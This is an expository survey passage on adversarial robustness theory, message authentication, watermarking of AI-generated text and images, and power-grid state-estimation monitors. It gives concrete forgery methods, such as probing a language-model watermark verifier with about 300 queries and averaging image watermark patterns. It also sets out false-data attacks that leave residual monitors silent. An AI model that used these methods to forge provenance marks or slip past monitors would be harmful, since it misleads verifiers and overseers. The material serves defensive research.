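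Degwekar and colleagues show that no efficient robust classifier exists if F is replaced with a function that efficient programs cannot predict better than chance, such as a random function. A random yes-or-no function of 100 bits has 2¹⁰⁰ independent values, too many for any practical program to store. This version requires no cryptographic assumption, but producing the examples is infeasible unless one-way functions exist.

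In a third task, one class consists of the codewords of a random linear code, and the other of the same codewords with every bit flipped. From enough examples, a learner can work out the code with simple algebra and even produce new members of both classes. But once the attacker flips some bits at random, the algebra no longer helps, and no efficient learner does better than chance under the learning parity with noise (LPN) assumption or the related learning with errors (LWE) assumption. A classifier with secret information about the code can efficiently correct about 0.1√m flipped bits out of m, while a classifier with unlimited time can correct 0.1m. For m = 10,000, that is 10 bits compared with 1,000.

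### The win-win argument

Degwekar and colleagues also proved a converse, that if an efficient robust classifier exists for a task but no efficient algorithm can learn one, then one-way functions exist, and therefore so does secret-key encryption.

The proof concerns the two classes after the attacker has altered them. A robust classifier can still tell them apart, so the TV between them is large, say above 0.9, and the ideal classifier is right more than 95% of the time. Yet no efficient learner can tell them apart. Cryptographers already knew how to build a one-way function from any two such sources, provided a computer can sample them efficiently. The earlier formula for the best possible accuracy, ½ + TV/2, therefore holds only for defenders with unlimited time. With limited computing power, a defender's accuracy may stay near ½ even when TV is close to 1.

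The result is useful either way, because defenders get a robust classifier or cryptographers get a new tool. Under some further conditions, the tool would be a weak form of public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key can read it. Degwekar and colleagues would find it very surprising if ordinary tasks such as recognizing images led to such encryption. Their optimistic reading is that robust classifiers for these tasks are feasible to learn, but researchers have not yet found the algorithm.

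That reading is an unproved expectation about images. The converse also assumes a strong kind of failure, in which one efficient attacker defeats every efficient learner. If a different attack defeated each learning algorithm, defenders would be no better off, but the theorem would yield no cryptography.

### When limited computing power does not stop the attacker

When concentration of measure means that most inputs are near an error, an efficient attacker can sometimes find one. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) gives a polynomial-time attack for inputs with n independent features and a classifier with a constant error rate, such as 1%. The attack changes about √n features and succeeds almost every time. The attacker only needs to query the classifier, check true labels and draw new random inputs.

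Roughly, the attack goes through the features in order. At each one, the attacker uses sampling to estimate the probability of an error, given the values fixed so far. If another value would raise this probability by about 1/√n or more, the attacker switches to it. The probability can't rise above 1, so about √n switches are enough.

The theorem does not depend on a hardness assumption, so no progress in cryptography can protect a defender to whom it applies. Like the earlier existence theorem, it applies only when the attacker's budget limits the number of changed features and the features are independent, so it does not cover photographs, whose pixels are dependent.

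The same method works on training data. If a classifier trained on m random examples has a constant probability of getting a particular input wrong, an attacker who may replace about √m of the examples can make this error almost certain, even if every replacement has a correct label. For a million examples, that is about 1,000 replacements, or 0.1% of the data. In Barni and Tondi's game, the attacker needed a fixed share of the training samples because there was no existing weakness to amplify.

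### A task that protects the classifier only against efficient attackers

*Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) showed that computing power can matter when features depend on each other. The construction uses digital signatures, which anyone can check with a public verification key but only the holder of the matching signing key can produce. It starts with any classifier that is accurate on ordinary inputs but easy to fool with small changes, and adds two attachments to each input x.

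1. Generate a new pair of keys and sign x with the signing key.
2. Encode the verification key with an error-correcting code.
3. Submit x, the signature and the encoded key together. The signing key stays secret.

The new classifier decodes the verification key and checks the signature. If the check fails, it reports tampering. Otherwise it passes x to the old classifier.

Suppose an attacker may change a limited number of bits. Changing only the signature doesn't help, because x stays the same. Changing x invalidates the signature, and the attacker cannot feasibly produce a new one without the signing key. The attacker could try to substitute their own verification key, for which they can sign anything, but the decoder restores the original key unless they change more bits than the limit allows.

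An attacker with unlimited time can try every possible signature for the altered x. Suppose ten changed bits fool the old classifier, signatures have 500 bits, and the code corrects up to 1,000 changed bits. The unlimited attacker then needs at most 510 changes, while an efficient attacker fails even with 1,000. This does not contradict Mahloujifar and Mahmoody's theorem, because the signature depends on every bit of x and so the features are not independent.

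This protection depends on the budget, because an attacker who may submit anything can generate a new pair of keys, sign an input of their choice and pass the check. The thief at the bank's face check can do this unless the bank accepts only keys it already trusts.

Some classifiers, such as one that reads traffic signs for a car, have to give an answer and cannot report tampering. Garg and colleagues built a second task for this case. Inputs of class 1 carry many copies of a valid signature, and inputs of class 0 carry many copies of an invalid one. The classifier answers 1 if any copy is valid. An efficient attacker can neither forge a signature for a class 0 input nor destroy every copy in a class 1 input. An attacker with unlimited computing power can forge one copy in each class 0 input, so the classifier always answers 1 and is no more accurate than a coin toss.

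Signatures exist if one-way functions do, but Garg and colleagues need short signatures, so they assume one-way functions that take exponential time to invert. They also proved that if unlimited attackers succeed noticeably more often than efficient ones, then some NP problems are hard on average, not just in rare cases. Whether the approach could protect a natural task such as image classification remains open, since the signature doesn't improve the old classifier and someone has to attach it before the attacker gets the input.

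### Detecting altered inputs is almost as hard as classifying them

The option to report tampering seems to make a defender's job much easier. For example, suppose a door opens for several employees and records who entered, and an employee who wants to pass for a colleague can alter their own appearance by at most ε. A system that can report tampering instead of naming someone does not have to recognize the employee behind the disguise.

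In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that letting a classifier reject inputs at most doubles the distance at which it can be robust. A detector here is a classifier that may also reject an input. It is robust at distance ε for a given input if it classifies the unaltered input correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies everything within ε of it. Any such detector can be used to build a classifier that never rejects and is robust at ε/2, with an error rate under attack no higher than the detector's.

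The classifier first runs the detector and uses its label if there is one. If the detector rejects the input, the classifier searches all inputs within ε/2 for one that the detector accepts, and uses the label the detector gives it. To see why this works, suppose the attacker has moved an input x by at most ε/2. The search must find something, because x is within ε/2 of the altered input and the detector accepts it. Any input the search finds is also within ε/2 of the altered input, so it is within ε of x, where the detector gives no wrong labels.

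If two employees' faces correspond to the points 0 and 10 on a line, a detector that accepts only these exact points is robust at every distance below 10. A classifier that must always choose an employee can pick the one whose point is nearer, and is robust at every distance below 5. Tramèr also proved the reverse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 gives a detector robust at ε. The detector rejects an input if the classifier gives a different label to any point within ε/2 of it.

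The search over all nearby inputs is usually infeasible for a neural network, so the theorem does not give defenders a practical classifier. But it needs no hardness assumption, and defenders can use it to check claims about detectors. If a detector has a certain accuracy at ε, then a classifier with the same accuracy at ε/2 must exist. If the claimed accuracy is far higher than any known classifier achieves at ε/2, either the detector's designers have made an unreported breakthrough in robust classification, or they tested the detector against attacks that were too weak.

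Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and 12 failed it. One had a claimed accuracy of 75% on CIFAR-10 at a straight-line distance of 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at 1.45, but the best known classifier reached only 30% at that distance. Another was said to detect changes to MNIST digits larger than the distance between a typical digit and the nearest image of a different digit. Most of the designers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, not against attackers who adapt to the detector, and stronger attacks later broke several of the detectors. For certified defences, the two accuracies were close, at 39% for a classifier at 4/255 and 37% for a detector at 8/255.

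With the most robust CIFAR-10 network listed earlier, which reached 70.69% at 8/255, the check now casts doubt on any detector reported to reach much more than 71% at 16/255. Such a result could still be true, because a slow classifier might be more robust than any fast one. Tramèr considers that unlikely for images, since a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power, and his construction needs no additional data. The check also requires a true distance, in which a detour is never shorter than the direct route. This rules out the usual measure of a sticker's size, the number of adjacent pixels it covers.

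The reduction also doesn't show that detection is computationally hard whenever robust classification is. It turns an efficient detector into an inefficient classifier, so an efficient detector may exist even if no efficient algorithm can classify robustly.

### Detection and mitigation

A defender who suspects an attack can flag the input (detection) or use more computing power to get the right answer anyway (mitigation). *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) compares defences of both kinds. In its model, the attacker sends a batch of inputs, and the defender answers each one and may flag the batch. The attacker wins if most of the answers, or at least a fixed share, are wrong and the defender flags the batch about as often as it would flag a batch of natural inputs.

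For classification, they consider one party with computing power S and opponents with less than about √S, for example a trillion operations against a million. They prove that if a task is learnable with slightly less than √S, then either a single attack defeats every such smaller defender, or a single published classifier with a flagging rule withstands every such smaller attacker. The proof treats the contest as a zero-sum game and needs no hardness assumption. The second outcome is stronger than the mere absence of a universal attack, which implies only that each attack fails against some defender, possibly a different one each time.

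The guarantees are weak, however. With one choice of constants, the attack causes errors on at least 10% of inputs and changes the flag rate by at most one percentage point. The defence either keeps errors below 25% or changes the flag rate by at least 0.005 percentage points. If the defender flags about half of all inputs, detecting a change of 0.005 points takes hundreds of millions of inputs.

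Mitigation can achieve more in generative tasks, where a question has many valid answers. Gluch and colleagues built a task in which a defender can withstand attackers who have about K examples. The defender trains on about K examples and uses about √K more after seeing the attacker's inputs. If a defender instead trains on K examples and then publishes a fixed model and flagging rule, even attackers with little more than √K examples can defeat it. When K is one million, the first defender uses about 1,000 extra examples. A similar result holds for running time in a second task.

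Both separations need strong cryptographic assumptions. These include the existence of encryption that allows computation on encrypted data, short proofs that a computation was correct, and problems that parallel computers cannot solve faster. The tasks are also artificial, although Gluch and colleagues cite experiments in which reasoning models became more robust when they computed for longer. They did not prove such an advantage for a face check, which only accepts or rejects.

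A defender may also need to mitigate weaknesses in a classifier that someone else trained. Quanta Magazine (2023) reports a proof that whoever trains a classifier may be able to hide weaknesses in it that are as hard to detect as modern encryption is to break. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) shows that repairing the classifier without finding these weaknesses is no easier than learning the task from scratch if the labels follow no pattern and the defender can only query the classifier.

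### Which assumptions still stand

Two events in late 2026 could have undermined these theorems. In October, an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the conjecture that 3SAT, a standard logic problem in NP, takes exponential time in the number of variables n. According to Aaronson (2026), the new algorithm takes roughly exp(n/√log n) time, which is less than exponential but still more than any polynomial.

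The theorems above require problems that take more than polynomial time on average, which the new algorithm does not rule out. None of them assumes ETH. An attacker could write the search for a spoof as a 3SAT problem, but this takes about one variable for each basic operation of the classifier, so the algorithm would be far too slow for any real network.

The assumption most like ETH is that exponentially hard one-way functions exist, which Garg and colleagues use to keep their signatures short. The refutation rules out such functions only if a circuit with barely more gates than input bits can compute them. The construction also works under a weaker assumption. If inverting the function on κ bits took only 2^√κ steps, the designer could set κ = (log₂ n)⁴. Inversion would then take n^(log₂ n) steps, which grows faster than any polynomial in n, and the signatures would still be short compared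 with n.

In December, OpenAI and Anthropic announced they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms but said the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers. Some of those standards are based on lattice problems closely related to LWE.

| Result | Hardness assumption | Status in December 2026 |
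|---|---|---|
| Hidden directions (Bubeck and colleagues) | None, but only for statistical queries | Proved |
| Generator with secret factors (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues) | Quadratic residuosity | In doubt; large quantum computers would break it |
| Secret function (Degwekar and colleagues) | One-way functions | Stands |
| Noisy codewords (Degwekar and colleagues) | LPN or LWE | No known break |
| Attack on independent features (Mahloujifar and Mahmoody) | None | Proved |
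| Signed inputs (Garg and colleagues) | One-way functions that are hard enough for short signatures | Stands |
| Detection to classification (Tramèr) | None | Proved |
| Attack or defence in classification (Gluch and colleagues) | None | Proved |
| Mitigation in generative tasks (Gluch and colleagues) | Several advanced cryptographic tools | No known break |

The quadratic residuosity assumption is in doubt because it is false if factoring is easy, and much of the older cryptography on the internet depends on factoring or similar problems. It is unclear from the announcement whether factoring is among the weaknesses. Even if the assumption were false, the secret-function task would still show that learning a robust classifier can be infeasible.

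The assumption that one-way functions exist is much harder to refute, because an attack on one algorithm eliminates only one candidate. One-way functions could exist even if all public-key encryption failed. Cryptographers call this possibility Minicrypt, and a comment posted by Willison (2026) raises it in connection with AI's growing skill at breaking codes. The secret-function task and signatures would both still work in that case. A defender who uses signatures still has to choose a particular scheme, and for now the post-quantum ones are safer.

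## Secret keys, signatures and forged watermarks

Signatures protect a classifier because the defender holds a secret that the attacker lacks. *Codes Which Detect Deception* (Gilbert, MacWilliams and Sloane, 1974) studies how well such a secret protects against an attacker with unlimited computing power. Its example is a casino whose manager under-reports the slot machines' takings and keeps the difference. The owner fits each machine with a device that encrypts the day's takings with a secret key and punches the result onto a paper tape, which the manager mails to the owner. The manager can send a different tape, and knows the takings, the encryption method and the contents of the original tape, but not the key.

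### Impersonation and substitution

In *Authentication Theory/Coding Theory*, Simmons (1985) treats the problem as a game. A sender and a receiver share a key, which determines the messages that the receiver accepts. The attacker knows everything about the system except the key and can attack in two ways. In impersonation, the attacker sends a message before the sender has sent any. In substitution, the attacker intercepts a genuine message and replaces it with one that has different content, as with the manager's false tape.

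In a common design, the sender computes a short string, called a tag, from the content and the key, and adds it to the content. The lecture notes *Message Authentication* (2009) compare two ways of choosing the tag when the content is a single bit and there are four equally likely keys.

| Design | Content | Key 1 | Key 2 | Key 3 | Key 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two tags | 0 | a | a | b | b |
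| Two tags | 1 | a | b | a | b |
| Four tags | 0 | a | b | c | d |
| Four tags | 1 | a | b | c | d |

With four tags, an impersonator guesses the right one with probability ¼. But each tag belongs to only one key, so an attacker who sees a genuine message learns the key and can always replace the content. With two tags, impersonation succeeds half the time. If the attacker then sees content 0 with tag a, the key must be 1 or 2, and the correct tag for content 1 is a under key 1 and b under key 2. Substitution therefore also succeeds only half the time.

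### The square-root bound

No design can do better than the two-tag one with four keys. To see why, suppose there are N equally likely keys, and let p be the success probability of the best impersonation. No message can then be valid under more than pN keys, or sending it would succeed more often than p. An attacker who intercepts a genuine message therefore has at most pN keys left to consider. The most likely of them is correct with probability at least 1/(pN), and the attacker can use it to compute a valid message with different content. This gives

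probability of impersonation × probability of substitution ≥ 1/N

so at least one of the two probabilities is 1/√N or more. Gilbert and colleagues first proved this bound, under slightly narrower conditions than Simmons.

A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, so an attacker with unlimited computing power can succeed with probability at least 2⁻⁶⁴, or about one in 18 quintillion. That is far more likely than guessing the key. If the design achieves the 2⁻⁶⁴ minimum, an attacker who makes a million attempts per second for a year has only about a one in 600,000 chance of succeeding.

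A simple design does reach it for content of up to 64 bits. The key is two 64-bit numbers, a and b, and the tag for content x is ax + b, computed in a finite number system with 2⁶⁴ elements. For an impersonator, every tag is equally likely, so a guess is right with probability 2⁻⁶⁴. After seeing one genuine message, the attacker can calculate b for any given a, but every value of a is still equally likely. For any other content, each value of a gives a different tag, so the attacker's best guess is again right with probability 2⁻⁶⁴.

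Maurer (1999), in *Information-Theoretic Cryptography*, states the bounds for keys that need not be equally likely. Write H(K) for the entropy of the key, which is its average uncertainty in bits, I(C;K) for the number of bits that a message C reveals about the key, and H(K|C) for the number that remain unknown. Then

probability of impersonation ≥ 2^(−I(C;K))

probability of substitution ≥ 2^(−H(K|C))

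The two exponents add up to H(K). A receiver recognises a genuine message by its relation to the key, so for impersonation to be hard, a message has to reveal a lot about the key. That information no longer protects against substitution. Maurer interprets this to mean that half of the key protects against each attack.

The impersonation bound follows from a test between two distributions, like the earlier results. *Authentication Over Noisy Channels* (Lai et al., 2009) credits Maurer with this derivation. Suppose the attacker draws a message from the genuine distribution, independently of the key in use. The message alone looks genuine, so the receiver can detect the forgery only by checking whether the message and key are related, as they are in a genuine transmission. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between genuine and forged message–key pairs is I(C;K). A receiver who never rejects a genuine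 message must therefore accept this forgery with probability at least 2^(−I(C;K)).

An attacker's chance of success can also depend on knowing what an intercepted message means. Simmons gives a system with four keys in which an attacker who sees only the encoded message succeeds half the time, while one who also knows its meaning can work out the key and always succeeds.

### The cost of using a key twice

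The design with tag ax + b fails completely if the sender uses the key for two messages, because two equations are enough to find a and b. This is the same weakness as in the hidden-parity source, whose rule an attacker could find from enough leaked samples. Maurer gives the general limit. If the sender authenticates n messages with the same key, an attacker with unlimited computing power can succeed with probability at least

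2^(−H(K)/(n+1))

With a 128-bit key, this is 2⁻⁶⁴ for one message, 2⁻³² for three, and one half for 127. To keep it at 2⁻⁶⁴ for 1,000 messages, the sender and receiver would need a shared key of at least 64,064 bits.

The key can be much shorter than the content it authenticates. For a million bits of content and an attacker's success probability of 2⁻⁶⁴, the 1974 design needs a key of two million bits, but a later design by Gemmell and Naor needs only about 340 bits. Naor, Segev and Smith proved in *Tight Bounds for Unconditional Authentication Protocols* that the key needs at least 126 bits of entropy for the same success probability, even if the sender and receiver can exchange several messages to authenticate one.

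They also proved that a system can beat this limit only if the attacker's computing power is limited and one-way functions exist. If such functions exist, the sender can compute each tag with a pseudorandom function. An efficient attacker who has seen a million tags still cannot predict the tag for new content. An attacker with unlimited computing power could try every key until one fits all the tags.

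### Digital signatures

A shared key cannot settle a dispute over who sent a message, since anyone who can check a tag can also make one. The casino owner could invent a tape and accuse the manager of sending it. Simmons excludes this problem by assuming that the sender and receiver trust each other completely.

Digital signatures avoid this problem because nobody can use the public key that checks a signature to make one. The standard definition of security gives the attacker the public key and signatures on any messages the attacker asks for. The scheme is unforgeable if no efficient attacker has more than a negligible chance of producing a valid signature on a message that the key holder never signed. Negligible means the chance falls, as the key gets longer, faster than one divided by any fixed power of the key length.

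An attacker with unlimited computing power can try every possible signature, so the defender gives up the unconditional bound of 2⁻⁶⁴ for a guarantee that depends on a hardness assumption. In return, the defender can sign any feasible number of messages with one key, and anyone can check the signatures.

### Watermarks and false attribution

Companies that provide AI models can use a secret key to watermark their models' output, hiding a pattern in the text or images that a verifier with the right key can find. In the best schemes, the watermark is undetectable, meaning that no efficient observer without the keys can distinguish marked output from ordinary output. For someone with the key, the distributions of marked and human text are far apart, so the limits on detecting text without a watermark don't apply.

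For watermarks, the genuine source is the marked model, and a spoof is content that carries the model's watermark but that the model did not produce. An attacker might put a company's watermark on a dangerous text to make the company look responsible for it. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (Lin, Shahabi and Song, 2026) distinguishes three properties.

- **Robustness:** no efficient attacker can take an output and make a close copy that fails verification.
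- **Soundness:** no attacker who acts independently of the keys can produce a text that passes verification.
- **Unforgeability:** no efficient attacker who can use the marked model can produce a text that passes verification but is far from every output they have seen.

For robustness and unforgeability, the attacker also gets the verification key if it is public. If the key is secret, the attacker may submit texts to the verifier and see its decisions.

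Robustness limits false rejections, and the other two limit false acceptances. Soundness is enough for a company filtering its own model's output out of its training data, because honest writers don't try to match a secret key, but it is not enough to prove who produced a text.

### Why a sound watermark can still be forged

Suppose a provider secretly lists half of 10,000 common words and makes its model prefer them. The verifier accepts a text of 200 different words if at least 150 are on the list. A person who knows nothing about the list will use about 100 listed words, and the probability of reaching 150 is less than one in a trillion, so the watermark is sound in practice.

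An attacker who has seen many of a model's watermarked outputs can forge the watermark by counting words. The words that the model uses unusually often are probably on the watermark's list of favored words. The attacker can then use enough of them in a new text on any subject.

An attacker who can submit texts to the verifier needs only one output.

1. Replace the words of a marked text one at a time until the verifier rejects it. The text now has 149 listed words, and the last replacement is not on the list.
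2. Put a new word in that position. If the verifier accepts the text, the word is on the list.
3. Repeat this with other words. About 300 queries will find 150 listed words, enough for a forgery.

Lowd and Meek's attack on linear spam filters used the same idea. Soundness doesn't rule out either method of forging, because its definition covers only attackers who have seen neither outputs nor decisions.

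Honest users can also lose the protection of soundness. If someone reads a model's answer and rewrites it thoroughly, the new text is not independent of the key and may still pass verification. Lin and colleagues add that as marked text spreads, text written entirely by people may come to share some of its patterns.

### The conflict between signatures and editing

A provider could try to prevent forgery by signing each block of text and hiding the signature in the next block. Lin and colleagues describe how Christ and Gunn (2024) and Fairoze and colleagues (2025) use this approach. The model writes a block as usual. The provider signs it and steers the model's random choices in the next block so they encode the signature. A verifier extracts the signature and checks it against the first block.

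An attacker can't use this signature for a different first block, but changing a single bit of the signed block also invalidates the signature. If blocks have 1,000 bits and an editor changes 1% of the bits at random, only about one block in 23,000 stays intact.

A better ordinary signature would not help, because robustness conflicts with unforgeability. A robust watermark detector must still accept a marked text after someone changes one word, but under the usual definition of a signature, any accepted message that the key holder did not sign is a forgery. Garg and colleagues did not face this conflict when they attached signatures to a classifier's inputs, because they wanted every altered input to fail the check.

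Lin and colleagues resolve the conflict by requiring a forgery to be far from every text the marked model produced, rather than just different. The designer chooses how to measure closeness, and the verifier should accept a text if and only if it is close to something the model produced.

### Signatures that tolerate small changes

The construction relies on a hash, a short summary of a longer string. With this kind of hash, anyone can tell whether two strings are close from their summaries alone, even if an attacker who knows the hash function chooses the strings.

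To sign a block, the provider computes its hash and signs the hash with an ordinary digital signature. The robust signature consists of the hash and the signature on it. To check another block against it, the verifier does two things:

1. Check that the ordinary signature on the hash is valid.
2. Hash the other block and compare the two hashes to see whether the blocks are close.

A forger has to break either the ordinary signature scheme or the hash. If the forged signature is new, the forger has broken the signature scheme. If the forger reuses a genuine signature with a block far from the signed one, the hash must have wrongly classified the two as close.

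The watermark is a chain of such signatures. The model writes the first block freely, and each later block encodes the robust signature of the block before it. The encoding must survive small changes so that the verifier can recover the signature. Lin and colleagues can use the earlier methods of hiding information in text to do this.

| Scheme | Who can verify | Share of changed bits it can survive | Stops forgers who have seen outputs |
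|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding of Christ and Gunn, without signatures | Key holder | A fixed share | No |
| Encoding of Fairoze and colleagues, without signatures | Anyone | A share that shrinks as blocks grow | No |
| Either encoding with ordinary signatures | As above | None in a signed block | Yes |
| Either encoding with robust signatures | As above | As without signatures | Yes, if the text is far from every output |

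The fixed share in the first row requires error-correcting codes from later work by Alrabiah and colleagues, which rely on a strong form of the learning parity with noise assumption. Both encodings also require the model to have enough freedom in its choice of words. A model that has to quote a law exactly, for example, cannot hide anything in its text. These requirements affect only robustness and undetectability. Protection against forgery holds however badly the encoding works, because the verifier always checks the text itself against a signature.

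*The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (Francati, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) proves that no sound watermark of this coded type can reliably survive removal if an attacker can change more than half of its encoded bits.

### What counts as close

Lin and colleagues measure closeness by Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two strings of equal length differ. Each block of the copied passage must differ from the original in at most a fixed share of its bits. With blocks of 1,000 bits and a limit of 5%, an editor may change up to 50 bits in every block, but a passage with 60 changes in one block fails the condition, even if the rest is untouched.

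This measure suits replaced words better than inserted or deleted ones. A word inserted near the start of a block shifts everything after it, and about half of the shifted bits then differ from the original. The verifier tries every starting position, so an untouched run of blocks elsewhere in the text still passes. But an attacker can remove the watermark by adding a word to every block or by paraphrasing the text. Lin and colleagues expect that similar signatures for insertions and deletions are achievable.

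Hamming distance also does not measure changes in meaning. In a text about medicines, replacing "safe" with "unsafe" changes few bits but reverses the advice, and the altered text still passes verification. This is not a forgery under the definition, although readers may blame the provider for the advice.

Two details of the scheme help an attacker. The chain protects every block except the last, which carries the signature of the block before it but has no signature of its own. This unprotected block makes up half of the accepted passage if the verifier requires two blocks, but only a tenth if it requires ten. The verifier also accepts any text that contains a long enough marked passage, so an attacker can surround a harmless answer from the model with their own paragraphs.

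For these cases, Lin and colleagues add a way to recover the original. The verifier can use their hash to find which bits of a close copy have changed, undo the changes, and read what the model wrote. A reader can then see that the model wrote "safe", or that it produced only one paragraph out of ten. A provider that uses the watermark to settle accusations should publish the recovered passage along with the verdict.

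### Forged watermarks in images

Many image watermarks add much the same pattern to every picture, which makes them easy to copy. *MetaSeal* (Zhou, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who has several marked images and their originals. The attacker subtracts each original from its marked version, averages the differences and adds the result to a new image. If the pattern does not depend on the picture, the new image may pass verification. Zhou and colleagues therefore sign a description of what the image shows and hide the signature in the image as a visual pattern similar to a QR code.

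A signature that accepts similar images needs a reliable measure of visual similarity, which is harder to find than a measure of similarity between strings of bits. Lin and colleagues discuss another paper by Fairoze and colleagues, who tried neural networks that summarize images and easily found images that look different but have similar summaries. With such a measure, an image can look nothing like any marked image and still count as close to one, so the proof of unforgeability does not rule out this kind of forgery.

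### How many outputs a forger needs

The bounds for shared keys depend on how many messages an attacker has seen. Gesny and Giboulot (2026), in *Optimizing and Securing the Modern Watermarking Channel for Images*, similarly define a watermark's security in terms of how many marked images an attacker has seen. In their scenario, a company marks each generated image with the identity of the user who requested it. The attacker knows the whole system except the secret key and has seen N marked images from various users, including at least one from a user called Camille. The attacker wants to put Camille's identity on another picture. The system is secure for N images if seeing them does not raise the attacker's average chance of success above that of a random guess.

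By this definition, several leading image watermarks have no security, because they have no secret key. Each uses one neural network to write the mark and another to read it. The reading network turns an image into a vector of L numbers, and a final linear step converts the vector into the hidden bits. Even if the company kept this step secret, an attacker could find it by marking L + 1 images (769 when L = 768) with known identities and solving a system of linear equations.

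Gesny and Giboulot's own design, SNW, places the hidden bits along secret directions in the L-dimensional space. An attacker can look for these directions with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. This works if the attacker has enough marked images and they vary more along the secret directions than along others. To hide the difference, SNW adds random noise in the remaining directions. The variation is equal in all directions when M/L of the signal's energy carries the message, where M is the number of hidden bits before error correction.

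The noise takes energy away from the message. Suppose L = 768 and M = 256, and the vector the network reads has a correlation of 0.5 with the one the company embedded. The formulas give the following trade-off.

| Share of energy that carries the message | Images needed to find the directions by PCA | Hidden bits read correctly | Usable message after error correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,300 | 84% | 94 bits |
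| One half | 31,000 | 76% | 53 bits |
| One third | No number is enough | 72% | 36 bits |

A popular image service produces 31,000 images quickly, so only the last row offers lasting protection unless the company changes its key often. Using all 768 dimensions for the message removes this trade-off because no directions are left over. Gesny and Giboulot tested this version, which carried up to 656 usable bits, compared with at most 256 for the best earlier system with the same network architecture.

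They call this version perfectly secure against PCA, a much weaker guarantee than unforgeability. PCA uses only variances and correlations. Many higher moments also matched in the hidden-directions task of Bubeck and colleagues, but they need not match here. If every hidden value is +1 or −1, the vectors are not normally distributed along the secret directions, and independent component analysis, a standard method, can use this to look for those directions. The design also permits normally distributed hidden values, which would remove that clue.

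### Forging without the key

An attacker who has one of Camille's images may not need to find the secret key. The reading network turns that image into a vector, and the key turns the vector into Camille's identity. If the attacker can alter another picture so that the network gives it nearly the same vector, the verifier will read Camille's identity there too. The altered picture is an adversarial example, with the watermark reader as the classifier.

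Gesny and Giboulot argue that researchers should study the secrecy of the key and the robustness of the network separately. An attacker who learns the key can write any identity on any image. An adversarial example alters one image, and the same alteration may not work on others. The size of the alteration depends on how sharply the network's output can change. Broken Arrows, a watermark from 2008, converts images to vectors with a transform that preserves distances, so a small change to the image cannot cause a large change in the vector, but the newer neural networks have no such limit.

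SNW's training makes it harder to transfer a mark by simply adding it to another picture, but Gesny and Giboulot leave adversarial examples to other work. Choosing a new key lets a company shut out an attacker who has estimated the old one, but it doesn't stop adversarial examples, because the network that reads the mark is the same for every key.

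## Monitoring systems whose sensors the attacker partly controls

A signature can prove that a reading came from a particular sensor and that nobody changed it on the way, but not that the sensor measured the right thing. *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems* (Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues) describes how an attacker can heat the air around a temperature sensor. The sensor then sends a false temperature with a valid signature.

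Operators of power grids and water networks therefore also check whether their sensor readings are consistent with each other. A monitor that does this is a classifier whose genuine inputs are readings from a system operating normally. A spoof is a set of readings that the attacker has partly made up, and the attacker is limited mainly by which sensors they control.

### A monitor that looks for contradictions

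The control centre of a power grid has to estimate the voltage angle at each junction, or bus, because these angles determine where the power flows. It does so from meters across the grid. Call the q unknown angles the state x, and the p meter readings z. In the simplified linear model that engineers often use,

z = Hx + e

where e stands for the meters' errors. H is a table with a row for each meter and a column for each unknown, and depends on the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines.

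When there are more meters than unknowns, the readings can be inconsistent. The monitor finds the estimate x̂ that fits them best and raises an alarm if the residual z − Hx̂ is too large. To measure its size, the monitor divides each entry by the standard deviation of that meter's error and sums the squares. If the errors are normally distributed, this sum follows a chi-squared distribution with p − q degrees of freedom, so the operator can set the threshold to give any desired false-alarm rate.

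For example, suppose three meters measure x₁, x₂ and x₁ − x₂. Readings of 10, 4 and 6 are consistent. If the first meter reads 13 instead, the mismatch is 3, because 13 − 4 is 9, not 6. The monitor's best estimate becomes x₁ = 12 and x₂ = 5, which leaves each meter off by 1. If the meters' errors have a standard deviation of 1, a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 5% raises an alarm when the mismatch exceeds about 3.4. It detects a single meter that is off by 3 about 41% of the time, and one that is off by 10 almost always.

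### False data that fit together

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed how to defeat every monitor of this kind. The attacker chooses an error c to introduce into the estimated state and adds a = Hc to the readings. The estimate moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is exactly the old one. An alarm that would have stayed silent without the attack stays silent with it, however large c is.

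The attack works because the altered readings have the same distribution as genuine readings from a grid in state x + c. The total variation distance between the two distributions is zero, so no other test of the same readings can do better unless the operator has a separate reason to doubt that the grid is in that state.

In the example with three meters, an attacker who controls any two can choose a change of any size.

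| Meters under the attacker's control | Added to the three readings | Error in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| First and third | c, 0, c | x₁ too high by c |
| Second and third | 0, c, −c | x₂ too high by c |
| First and second | c, c, 0 | Both too high by c |

An attacker with only one meter can't do this. To leave the second and third readings unchanged, for instance, the attacker needs c₂ = 0 and c₁ − c₂ = 0, so c₁ must be zero as well. A change to one meter may go unnoticed among the ordinary errors, but only if it is small.

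In general, control of any p − q + 1 meters is enough. Each meter the attacker doesn't control must keep its reading, which gives one linear equation for c. If the attacker controls k meters, there are p − k equations for the q components of c. These equations have a nonzero solution whenever there are fewer of them than unknowns, so the attacker succeeds if p − k < q, or k ≥ p − q + 1. A nonzero c always changes the readings, because the control centre can estimate the state only if H gives different readings for different states.

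This number is sufficient but often far more than the attacker needs. Liu and colleagues simulated attacks on standard test grids, the largest of which has 300 buses and 1,122 meters. One bus serves as the reference for the others, so there are 299 unknown angles, and the theorem guarantees that anyone who controls 824 meters can mount an attack. In the simulations, an attacker who controlled a random 30% of the meters succeeded about 60% of the time, and one who controlled a random 40% almost always succeeded. An attacker who could choose which meters to control needed only four.

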